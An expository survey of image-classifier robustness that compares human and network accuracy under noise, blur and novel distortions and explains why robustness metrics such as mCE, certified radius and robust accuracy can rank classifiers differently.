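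As the distortion grew, people continued to spread their answers over the 16 categories, but the networks settled on a few. ResNet-152 called almost every picture with strong uniform noise a bottle. Since every category had the same number of pictures, answering "bottle" every time gives an accuracy of 6.25%, the same as random guessing. The accuracy curve cannot distinguish these two kinds of failure, so Geirhos and colleagues also plotted the entropy of the answers, which is 4 bits when all 16 categories are chosen equally often and 0 when only one is chosen.

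They then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, but this ability rarely carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the noise left out, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

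These results show that the noisy pictures contained enough information and that a standard network could learn to use it, which rules out one explanation for the human lead. The networks of 2018 could not cope with a distortion that was new to them. In one small exception to the human lead, from the 2017 data, VGG-16 still classified 17.5% of pictures correctly at 1% contrast, while people were at chance.

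### Severity measured by lost visual information

A noise width and a blur radius have different units, so a person's threshold for noise cannot be compared directly with the threshold for blur. Shen and colleagues put different corruptions on one scale with Visual Information Fidelity, or VIF, a formula that estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives in the distorted version. Their severity is

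$$v=\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF})$$

which is 0 for the original picture and 1 when no visual information is left.

They collected human answers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The 7,718 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then chose among 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on pictures with 14 kinds of corruption and 50,000 on undistorted ones. Each person saw only about nine distorted pictures, so the data describe an average person and cannot give any individual's threshold.

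Geirhos and colleagues had avoided Mechanical Turk because researchers cannot control participants' screens, viewing distance or attention. Poor viewing conditions would mostly lower human accuracy, so they are unlikely to explain why humans outperform classifiers. Shen and colleagues also excluded people who failed a qualification test or sanity checks. This removes careless answers but may leave a group more attentive than average.

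For people and for each network, they fit a smooth curve of accuracy against v that can only fall. Two indices then compare the areas under and between the curves. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how much of the human performance a network reaches, and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures how far it exceeds people:

$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{A_{h>m}}{A_h},\qquad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{A_{m>h}}{A_m}$$

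A_h and A_m are the areas under the human and model curves. A_{h>m} is the area between the curves where the human curve is higher, and A_{m>h} is the area between them where the model curve is higher. An invented example with four equal severity ranges shows how they work.

| Severity v | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 90% | 80% | 30% | 73.75% |
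| Network | 95% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 68.75% |

People lead by 10 and 20 points in the middle ranges, an average of 7.5 over the whole scale, so the HMRI is 1 − 7.5/73.75, or 0.90. The network leads by 10 points in the last range, an average of 2.5, so the MRSI is 2.5/68.75, or 0.04. An HMRI of 1 would mean that the network's curve never falls below the human one. Dividing the network's area by the human area would give a higher figure, 0.93, because the network's lead on nearly unrecognisable pictures would offset some of its errors on clearer ones.

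The two indices can also rank networks differently. Under uniform noise, the vision transformer DeiT-B has a higher HMRI than the smaller DeiT-S because it stays closer to human performance up to a severity of about 0.8. DeiT-S has the higher MRSI because it is more robust beyond that point.

No network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy in Gaussian noise. The three best, including DINOv2, outperformed people only at severities above 0.85. The gap between networks and people was largest for blur. A standard ResNet-50 had an HMRI of 0.57 on glass blur, which rose to 0.77 after brief retraining on glass-blurred images.

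Three networks reached an HMRI of 1 for consistency in Gaussian noise, but this comparison favours networks. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so the human consistency score compares answers from different people and includes their ordinary disagreements. Each network is compared only with itself, so its score includes no such disagreements, and at low severity every network tested was more consistent than people.

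Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and networks is larger than earlier tests had shown. They attribute this partly to ImageNet-C, whose five fixed severities cover only some of the visual range. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it contained at least 20 pictures. For the nine corruptions in both tests, ImageNet-C covered 33% (motion blur and glass blur) to 59% (brightness) of the bins, and the new test covered 59% to 100%.

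Missing severity ranges affect how classifiers compare. ImageNet-C contains almost no images with Gaussian noise below a severity of 0.5. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise differ when Shen and colleagues average accuracy over the whole severity range, and another pair reverses rank. Human accuracy falls slowly at first and then quickly after a turning point, so a test that samples mainly severe noise leaves out much of the range where people do best.

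The size of the gap still depends on weighting every value of v equally, even though the same value of v can be harder for people under one corruption than another. The human curves are statistically indistinguishable across the four kinds of noise, and also across five kinds of blur, but other corruptions have turning points at different severities. VIF also cannot measure geometric changes such as rotation.

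### Unfamiliar distortions and the best models

By 2025, the corruptions in ImageNet-C were no longer new to the strongest models. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures resembling the benchmark's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. Scores on ImageNet-C had also levelled off, so it distinguished poorly between good models.

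As a third check, they compared the datasets using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the difference between the features a network extracts from two sets of images. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark, LAION-C. This is good evidence that LAION-C images look less like web images than ImageNet-C images do. Lower classifier scores on LAION-C are weaker evidence of novelty, since a distortion can also be hard because it destroys more of the picture.

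LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to photographs from 16 categories. "Mosaic" replaces tiles of the picture with other photographs of similar colour. "Glitched" shifts strips and colour channels. "Vertical lines" redraws the picture from short line segments. "Geometric shapes" covers it with figures, and "stickers" covers it with small patches of other photographs. "Luminance checkerboard" brightens and darkens alternate squares.

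The human data come from 19 students who each classified 600 pictures in a laboratory (11,400 trials). They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The table compares the students with EVA-G, the vision transformer with the highest overall score, and with ResNet-50. All figures are averages over the five strengths.

| | Best observer | Average observer | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
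|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 43.6% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 53.1% | 97.2% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 34.3% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 29.1% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| All six | 55.2% | 47.0% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, both between the scores of the average and the best observer. Li and colleagues describe the results as a paradigm shift because people had far outperformed the best models in earlier studies.

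The "best observer" score of 55.2% must combine the top scores of different people, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. About six people saw each distortion, with 300 pictures per person. Even if all six were equally able, chance would put the highest score 3 or 4 points above their average. EVA-G's overall lead of 12 points is therefore measured against a figure that slightly overstates human performance.

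That lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. EVA-G scores below the best observers on mosaic, vertical lines and glitched pictures, and close to the average observer on two of the three. Another model, EVA02-L, beats the best observer on vertical lines by 3 points, but people still outperform every model at the greatest strength.

Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise some heavily covered pictures from the background. Stickers hide 66% to 92% of the object, so little of it may be visible at the greatest strengths. Water around a hidden boat is a useful clue on a test set, but a system that relies on such clues will make mistakes when an object appears somewhere unusual. High accuracy on these pictures shows that the model can extract information people miss, but it is weaker evidence that the model can recognise the object itself.

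### Why the two studies disagree

Shen and colleagues found that no network matched people across the whole range. A year later, Li and colleagues found models that outperformed the best observers, but the two groups' experiments differ in several ways.

| | Shen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to view a picture | 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask | 2.5 seconds |
| Participants | 7,718 crowd workers | 19 students in a laboratory |
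| Human score | average person | best observer on each distortion |
| Distortions | noise, blur, brightness, frost, colour changes | six artificial distortions |
| Comparison | network must match people at every severity | best accuracy at each strength, and overall averages |

LAION-C's longer viewing time and use of the best observer both favour people, so these differences cannot explain the reversal, in which people do worse relative to the models. If Li and colleagues had shown each picture for 200 milliseconds, the models' lead would probably have been larger.

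The choice of models partly explains why the two studies differ. ResNet-50 is far behind the average observer on all six LAION-C distortions, so the studies' results are consistent for this older design. If Li and colleagues had tested only networks of that generation, they would have found a large human lead.

The comparison also depends on the type of distortion. Covering part of a picture or lighting it unevenly hurts people much more than it hurts the best models, while noise and blur remove detail that people can often do without. Li and colleagues suggest that some models may cope well with partly covered pictures because their training included filling in hidden parts of images.

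The scoring rule also contributes to the difference between the two studies' results. Applying the formulas of Shen and colleagues to the six averages in the LAION-C table gives EVA-G an HMRI of 0.94 against the best observers and an MRSI of 0.23. By these measures, EVA-G falls short of the observers on three distortions and exceeds them by a large margin on the other three, whereas its overall average shows only that it is ahead. Neither study shows that models are generally more or less robust than people. Testing the same models and observers on both sets of distortions, with the same viewing time, would separate these causes.

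### Agreement on which pictures are hard

A network may match human accuracy and still fail on completely different pictures. Error consistency measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same ones. The raw share of agreement is misleading because accurate observers agree often even if their errors have nothing in common. *More Accurate, Less Human* calculates that two independent observers with 95% accuracy agree in this sense on 90.5% of pictures (*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses the figure to justify correcting for chance). The corrected score is Cohen's kappa:

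$$\kappa=\frac{p_{obs}-p_{exp}}{1-p_{exp}}$$

Here p_obs is the observed share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose a person classifies 70 of 100 pictures correctly and a network 80, with both right on 63 and both wrong on 13. Then p_obs is 0.76 and p_exp is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62, so κ is (0.76 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.37. A κ of 1 means that the two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance.

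On LAION-C, Li and colleagues report values between 0 and 0.4 for models compared with people, though the caption of their plot gives 0.15 to 0.45. They infer that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

However, low agreement comes partly from higher accuracy. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain that a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. In the example above, the network is right on ten more pictures than the person, so they must disagree on at least ten, and κ cannot exceed 0.74. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA-G's accuracy is 97.2% and the average person's is 53.1%, so κ would be at most 0.06 even if EVA-G failed only on pictures that people also get wrong. For all six distortions together, the limit is about 0.60.

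LAION-C also has no human baseline for this measure. Each participant saw different pictures, so there is only one human answer per picture and agreement between people can't be calculated. On a set of silhouettes in *More Accurate, Less Human*, κ between pairs drawn from ten observers averaged only 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model with a κ of 0.4 would be near the average for two people on that task, although silhouettes may produce more or less agreement than mosaics and stickers.

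Klein and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for published results by repeatedly resampling the trials. The gap between human–human and human–model agreement remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. They recommend using pictures that people classify correctly about half the time. Such pictures lie close to the human threshold at 53% and provide enough successes and failures to compare.

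*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that viewing time also affects error consistency. The researchers blurred test pictures before giving them to a large CLIP model, but compared its answers with those people gave for the unblurred pictures. The model's κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, halving the remaining gap to human–human agreement.

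Their explanation is that people take in mostly coarse detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, and blurring gives the model similarly limited information. The gain may also come partly from accuracy, since Wolff and colleagues note that a model has to be about as accurate as people to agree with them as closely as possible. In either case, some of the difference between people and models in such experiments comes from what each could see rather than how they used it.

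Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, tackle the problem of comparing agreement across distortions of unequal difficulty. They measure severity by the drop in human accuracy itself:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{d}-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

The two terms in the numerator are the average human accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)). The denominator is the standard deviation across observers of the converted accuracies on undistorted pictures. If people average 95% on undistorted pictures and 75% on distorted ones, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is about −3.7.

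Unlike VIF, this score gives two distortions the same severity if people find them equally hard. But computing it requires human data for every distortion at every strength, and it cannot be used to test whether people find one distortion harder than another of the same severity, because equal severity means equal difficulty by definition.

Xu and colleagues applied the score to 65 combinations of distortion and strength. On 11 of them, people did not perform significantly above chance, so comparing errors there makes little sense because the human answers are mostly guesses. At milder strengths, vision-language models agreed with people most consistently, but no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. It is unclear whether convolutional networks or vision transformers are more human-like, because the paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other on this.

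Much of this newer research tests new models against older human data. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) compares 18 models with trials published in 2018 and 2021, and *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) analyses which categories people and networks confuse in the 2018 data. Wolff and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both use the 2021 data. Because these results rely on the same few observers and the same 200-millisecond exposure, they do not independently confirm how people see distorted pictures.

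### People and attacked pictures

Noise, blur and stickers are the same for every observer, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the change that fools one particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues nevertheless tried to estimate human accuracy on adversarial examples. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures misclassified by their best CIFAR-10 network, which had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

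People were right on about 64% of these pictures on average, and GPT-4 was right on 44%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would be right on all 7,371 pictures that the network had classified correctly, which gives an average of 90.46%. This assumption is generous, and if people mislabelled 5% of those pictures, their accuracy would be about 87%.

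The attack also causes people to misclassify some pictures. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the 2,629 attacked pictures than on the clean versions, but they labelled the clean versions second and may have recognised some of them. Removing the 727 pictures that the team judged invalid raises estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. This estimate is partly circular because the team used the same people's answers to help decide which pictures to remove.

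Bartoldson and colleagues compare their estimate of human performance with a prediction for networks. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy even with unlimited computing power, and they estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The human and network limits may match because attacks make about a tenth of the pictures invalid for everyone. But the match could also be accidental, because the human estimate uses pictures aimed at one network and the prediction extends far beyond any network they trained.

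The network that led RobustBench in 2024 still led it in April 2026. The newer human comparisons by Li, Wolff, Xu and their colleagues use fixed distortions, so they do not update the human estimate for adversarially attacked images.

The accuracies of 90% for people and 74% for the network were measured on pictures that AutoAttack produced by searching for the network's errors. Nobody searched for the changes that would most mislead people, so the 90% is not their worst-case accuracy. As Geirhos and colleagues observed in 2017, the possibilities for such a search are very limited in humans, so there is no known way to compare the two kinds of worst-case robustness quantitatively.

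By the standards used for networks, the human result comes from a weak attack. The 90.46% is therefore only an upper estimate of human robust accuracy on the original labels, and a search for perturbations that fool people might lower it considerably.

Average-case results cannot fill this gap either, because people, like networks, probably tolerate random changes far better than carefully chosen ones. In the 2017 noise experiment, random changes of up to 0.1 per pixel lowered people's accuracy by only about 5 points, even at low contrast. That limit is more than three times the CIFAR-10 attack budget of 0.031, though the experiment used larger photographs and a different task.

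The human score also depends on which network the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. In other experiments, attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when their time was limited. The more robust the network, the more an attack may have to change what the picture shows, so people are likely to score lower on the resulting pictures.

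Deciding what counts as a human error is also difficult. People usually supply the correct labels, so if most of them see a deer in an attacked picture of a horse, they are wrong only in comparison with the original photograph.

A fairer experiment could attack a separate network and show the resulting images to both people and the networks being compared, so that neither side faces an attack designed for it. However, this would measure resistance to transferred attacks, and both worst-case margins would remain unknown.

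## Why the metrics rank classifiers differently

A classifier's worst-case margin depends only on how close its nearest error is to the input. Its Gaussian-noise accuracy depends on errors about as far from the input as a typical noisy copy, and its corruption accuracy depends only on the points that a particular list of distortions produces. Two classifiers can therefore rank in a different order under different metrics, even if every measurement is exact.

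### When one classifier dominates

One classifier dominates another on a curve if its accuracy is at least as high at every point and higher at one or more of them. Suppose that classifier f dominates classifier g on every measured curve. Number all the points on all the curves, write A_k for the accuracy at point k, and let a score S be any weighted average whose weights w_k are not negative. The difference between the two scores is

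$$S(f)-S(g)=\sum_k w_k\,\big[A_k(f)-A_k(g)\big]$$

No term in the sum is negative, so f cannot get the lower score, whatever the weights. Robust accuracy at one budget puts all the weight on a single point. The average certified radius weights every radius equally, and mCE weights each corruption according to AlexNet's errors. Raising a curve cannot lower its median or threshold either, although these are not weighted averages.

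If the curves cross, the sum has at least one positive and one negative term, so the choice of weights determines whether f or g ranks higher. The right weights depend on how often each perturbation will occur and how much harm an error would do, which the accuracies don't measure. Risse and colleagues found crossings within a single norm, so the problem arises even there. It also arises between metrics, because the ball-shaped and cone-shaped error sets showed that a classifier can have a large margin without high noise accuracy, or the reverse.

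A classifier can dominate another and still rank lower on scores that measure the drop from clean accuracy. Network U, for example, beat network V on clean, noisy and foggy images but had the worse relative mCE. Dominance also covers only the measured curves. To be sure that f is at least as good as g under every perturbation, one would have to show that f's error set lies inside g's around every image, which is not feasible for large networks.

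### Three hypothetical classifiers

The accuracies below are invented. Each classifier is first in one column.

| | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 | Accuracy in Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | Average accuracy on common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| K | 30% | 90% | 72% |
| L | 25% | 78% | 84% |

The next table combines the three columns with different weights.

| Weight on robust accuracy, noise, corruptions | J | K | L |
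|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 67.0 | 74.4 | 68.6 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 65.0 | 67.2 | 71.0 |

Each classifier ranks first in one row. J's win in the first row depends on the choice of equal weights. If noise and corruptions share the remaining weight equally, J stays first only while robust accuracy has more than about 31% of the total, just below the 33% it has under equal weights.

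Equal weights also give the most influence to the column with the widest spread, here robust accuracy. If we rescale each column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, the averages are 0.33 for J, 0.50 for K and 0.47 for L, which moves J from first place to last. Averaging the ranks also puts K first. At a smaller attack budget, all three classifiers would keep more of their clean accuracy, so J's lead in robust accuracy would probably shrink or disappear.

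### Training that helps with blur and hurts with contrast

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial robustness and accuracy on realistic corruptions should improve together. Their own tests on CIFAR-10-C support this only in part. Relative to ordinary training, adversarial training gave the larger gain on blur, and training on Gaussian noise gave the larger gain on noise. Both methods lowered accuracy in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate and the ordinary one 85%.

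This loss barely changes the benchmark average. The benchmark has 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so losing 30 points on one of them lowers the average by only 0.4 points. A small gain on several kinds of blur would offset that drop.

Low contrast may be a problem for adversarially trained networks because, at the usual L-infinity budget, they learn to ignore changes of up to eight brightness steps. If contrast falls to a tenth of its original level, a difference of 80 steps between a horse and the grass behind it shrinks to eight.

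Another explanation involves spatial frequency, or how fine the patterns in an image are. Noise and blur mainly affect fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast mainly change broad areas of light and dark. In their 2021 paper on overlapping corruptions, Laugros and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks robust to one corruption of fine detail tend to be robust to others. A network that has learned to rely less on fine detail would do better in noise and blur, but it would depend more on the broad areas that fog disturbs. The accuracies that Ford and colleagues measured are consistent with both explanations, so they aren't enough alone to distinguish between them.

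*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that earlier studies disagreed on whether adversarial training improves robustness to common corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a related method, which trains a network to give similar scores to clean and attacked images, improved robustness on a smaller version of ImageNet-C. Another study found that adversarial training helped with elastic distortion and JPEG compression on 100 ImageNet classes. These results are consistent with the losses on fog and contrast, since the effect can differ between corruptions.

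*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) claims to prove that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Its experiments used two sizes of ResNet, trained to recognise five groups of animals from ImageNet. Experiments of this size can show that one kind of robustness does not guarantee the other, but not that the two are unrelated in general. An average effect near zero could also result from a large gain on blur cancelling a large loss on contrast.

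Their choice of distortions is a form of weighting. They left out JPEG compression because the ordinary network kept more than 97% of its accuracy under it. Leaving it out could hide another network's failure, since SqueezeNet did very poorly on JPEG compression in ImageNet-C.

### Smoothed classifiers on corrupted images

A comparison between certified radius and corruption accuracy is fair only if both are measured on the same smoothed classifier. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) measures both this way for seven methods of training the base network, all with σ = 0.25. The table shows four of the methods. SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier, and MACER trains it to increase an approximation of its certified radius.

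| Training | ACR on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | ACR on MNIST-C | Accuracy on MNIST-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.424 | 64.4% | 0.629 | 87.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 63.7% | 0.684 | 85.9% |
| MACER | 0.531 | 68.8% | 0.665 | 89.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 70.1% | 0.693 | 85.7% |

On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv has an average certified radius 28% larger than Gaussian training's but is no more accurate on corrupted images. Its accuracy is 0.7 points lower, which is too small a difference to count as a loss because Jeong and colleagues used only 100 images for each corruption and severity. Their own method, CAT-RS, has the largest radius and the highest corruption accuracy.

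On MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 distortions, CAT-RS has the largest average radius of all seven methods but the lowest accuracy. This test used all 10,000 digits for each distortion, so sampling error is a much smaller concern.

Brightness and fog account for CAT-RS's low accuracy. It scores 64.5% on brightened digits, compared with 91.6% for Gaussian training, and 35.8% in fog, compared with 54.7%. On the other 13 distortions, its average accuracy is 91.1%, compared with 89.2% for Gaussian training, so removing brightness and fog would reverse the order of the two methods.

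Brightening a white digit on a black background mostly lightens the background, which reduces contrast. The three methods that search for adversarial changes during training (SmoothAdv, SmoothMix and CAT-RS) score between 63% and 69% on brightened digits, while the other four score between 82% and 98%. Their lower scores resemble the loss that Ford and colleagues found at low contrast, and support the idea that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint differences.

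### Rankings of network designs

The studies of training methods above compare ways to train a network, while *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compares 49 network designs trained on ImageNet with nearly the same recipe. Most were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Others were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another. The table lists the five best designs on two tests.

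| Rank | ImageNet-C | AutoAttack, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNeXt-101 | ViTAE-S |
| 2 | WideResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 |
| 3 | ResNet-152 | DeiT-B |
| 4 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 |
| 5 | RepVGG-B3 | ViTAE-T |

The first list contains only convolutional networks and the second only transformers. However, the advantage of convolutional networks on corruptions depends on the training recipe. On the benchmark's own ImageNet-C score, where higher is better, ResNet-50 scores 41.4 and the transformer ViT-B/16 scores 29.9. When both are first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger image collection, ResNet-50 scores 42.7 and ViT-B/16 scores 50.2. The same pretraining lowers robustness to the benchmark's combined attacks.

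Whether adversarial training helps with corruptions also depends on the architecture. It makes convolutional networks worse on ImageNet-C but slightly improves ViT-B/16's score. It lowers clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% for ResNet-50 and from 66.6% to 60.1% for ViT-B/16.

Some reversals in rank come from measurement error rather than from differences between kinds of robustness. Tang and colleagues report that ViT beats ResNet under AutoAttack but loses to it under FGSM, a simple attack that takes one step along the gradient. At the same norm and budget, the lower accuracy for each network is closer to its true worst-case accuracy. By contrast, when DeiT beats ResNeXt under PGD at 0.5/255 but loses at 2/255, their curves of accuracy against budget may really cross.

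Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, evaluated a much larger set of designs, comprising all 6,466 distinct networks in a catalogue of small designs. Each network was trained the same way on CIFAR-10, with random flips and crops as the only distortions. They compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree.

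At severity 3 on CIFAR-10-C, the rankings of classifier designs on different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated. A design's rank on one corruption is therefore usually a poor guide to its rank on another, and its average score is sensitive to which corruptions are included. This is compatible with the finding that training on one kind of noise helps with other kinds, since a change in training can improve robustness to related distortions together even if differences in design do not.

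The rankings also differed between attacks, more than they did between budgets for the same attack. All the attacks used the L-infinity norm, so much of the disagreement at a given budget probably comes from imperfect searches for adversarial examples. None of the networks had adversarial training, and at larger budgets such networks misclassify almost every attacked image. The few images they still classify correctly may depend more on the attack than on the network.

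Even exact worst-case results would depend on which changes count as small. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) measures changes in a generative model's latent space, where each point is a short list of numbers from which the model produces an image. Altering these numbers can change visible features of the object while keeping the picture plausible. In three classification tasks, the classifiers that resisted the worst latent changes tended to be those with high clean accuracy, rather than those most robust to small pixel changes. The evidence for this pattern is limited because each task had only five classifiers.

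### Absolute and retained scores in medical imaging

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) shows how a ranking can depend on whether the score includes clean performance. It compares four small networks trained on seven collections of medical images, using 50 images per class and five random seeds. The paper's own network, ZACH-ViT, is a transformer that receives no information about where each patch lies in the image. ABMIL, one of the alternatives, learns how much weight to give each local part of an image. For most collections the score was macro-F1, which weights all classes equally, whatever their size.

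The table gives each network's average rank among the four (lower is better) and the share of its clean score it retained (higher is better).

| | ZACH-ViT | ABMIL |
|---|---|---|
| Rank on clean images | 1.57 | 3.29 |
| Rank on common corruptions | 1.57 | 3.14 |
| Score retained under corruptions | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Rank under PGD | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| Score retained under PGD | 0.18 | 0.30 |

ABMIL retains a larger share of its score under corruptions because its score on clean images is usually lower. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, its score falls from 0.257 to 0.253, so it keeps 98%. ZACH-ViT keeps 96%, falling from 0.461 to 0.443, but still scores far higher on the corrupted images. A hospital choosing between the two for this task would therefore have little reason to prefer ABMIL.

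ABMIL's first place under PGD is less secure. On BreastMNIST it leads TransMIL by 0.082 to 0.079, a gap much smaller than the standard deviations across training runs (0.061 and 0.050). Averaging ranks gives this small lead the same weight as a large one. On retinal scans (OCTMNIST), ABMIL ranks first with a score of only 0.040, which is too low to be of much practical use. The attack also took only ten steps, so a stronger search could change the order. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero warn against drawing broad conclusions about adversarial robustness and say that no single number fully captures robustness.

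### Choosing a metric by use

One reply to this problem is that a classifier's intended use determines the right metric. An operator who expects attackers needs worst-case results, while the owner of an outdoor camera that gets dusty needs accuracy on dusty pictures. This is a good reason to disregard some curves. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, for example, give corruptions more weight because small medical-imaging models are more likely to encounter blur, compression or scanner differences than an attacker who knows the network's gradients.

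Knowing how a classifier will be used narrows the choice of metric but doesn't settle it. An evaluator who expects an attacker still has to choose a norm and a budget, and someone trying to defeat a content filter can crop, rotate or recolour a picture instead of changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that small-norm attacks and common corruptions may not represent all realistic threats.

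A standard corruption score is also not enough to evaluate a classifier for the dusty camera. ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions do not include dust. The closest match is probably spatter, which does not count towards mCE. A low mCE could therefore reflect only corruptions that this camera never encounters. Photographs taken through a dusty lens would be a better test.

To choose a classifier, the operator also has to know how often the lens is dusty and how much harm an error on a dusty picture does. Suppose one classifier is 95% accurate on clear pictures and 70% on dusty ones, while another is 92% and 85% accurate. If q is the share of dusty pictures, their overall accuracies in percent are 95 − 25q and 92 − 7q, so the second classifier is more accurate overall only if q exceeds one sixth. If an error on a dusty picture does three times as much harm as one on a clear picture, the second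 classifier is the better choice once more than one picture in 16 is dusty.

Some systems face both attackers and bad weather. An operator can set a minimum for one measure and then compare the classifiers that meet it, instead of weighting the two threats. In the invented example above, requiring at least 50% robust accuracy leaves only J. Requiring 28% leaves J and K, and K is better on both other measures. The operator still has to justify the minimum, but that may be easier than justifying a set of weights.

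### When the metrics improve together

Disagreements between metrics may rarely matter, because different kinds of robustness often improve together. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. Robust networks often did considerably better on these images than an ordinary network, particularly if they were trained against L2 changes.

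Part of this association may come from clean accuracy, since Croce and colleagues note that higher robust accuracy often comes with higher clean accuracy. Metrics that correlate across many networks can also rank individual pairs differently. A Kendall correlation of 0.6 is fairly strong, but without ties it means the two metrics disagree on the order of one pair in five. Disagreement is more likely than average when the pair is two leading networks with similar scores.

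Tang and colleagues improved ViT-B/16 on all nine measures in their table with a variant they call half adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0%, the ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 42.3, and resistance to combined attacks at the smallest budget from 22.3% to 51.7%. This network is therefore preferable to the original however the measures are weighted, unless an unmeasured distortion matters.

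Pretraining on ImageNet-21K and half adversarial training both improve the original ViT-B/16 on corruptions. Pretraining gives the higher ImageNet-C score (50.2 against 42.3) but lowers resistance to the combined attacks, so the choice between them again depends on how much weight resistance to attacks deserves.

### What a fair comparison reports

A comparison of classifiers needs enough information for readers to check the ranking and apply their own weights. It should include the following.

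- **The exact classifier.** Every curve should describe the same trained network with the same preprocessing and voting procedure.
- **Full curves with intervals.** These should cover a range of attack budgets for each norm, several noise levels, and every corruption at every severity. The intervals should allow for the choice of test images and for random noise, and repeated training runs are necessary if the claim concerns a training method. For robust accuracy, the report should also name the attack and its settings and give certified lower bounds where they exist.
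- **Clean accuracy.** Readers need it to convert retained scores into absolute ones and to see whether a higher score under distortion comes at a cost on ordinary images.
- **Training exposure.** The report should list the noise, attacks, distortions and extra data used in training, and say which of them resemble the tests.
- **The weighting behind any single score.** This includes the choice of norm, budget, noise levels and corruptions, as well as any reference model. If the curves cross, the report should give the range of weights over which the winner stays first.
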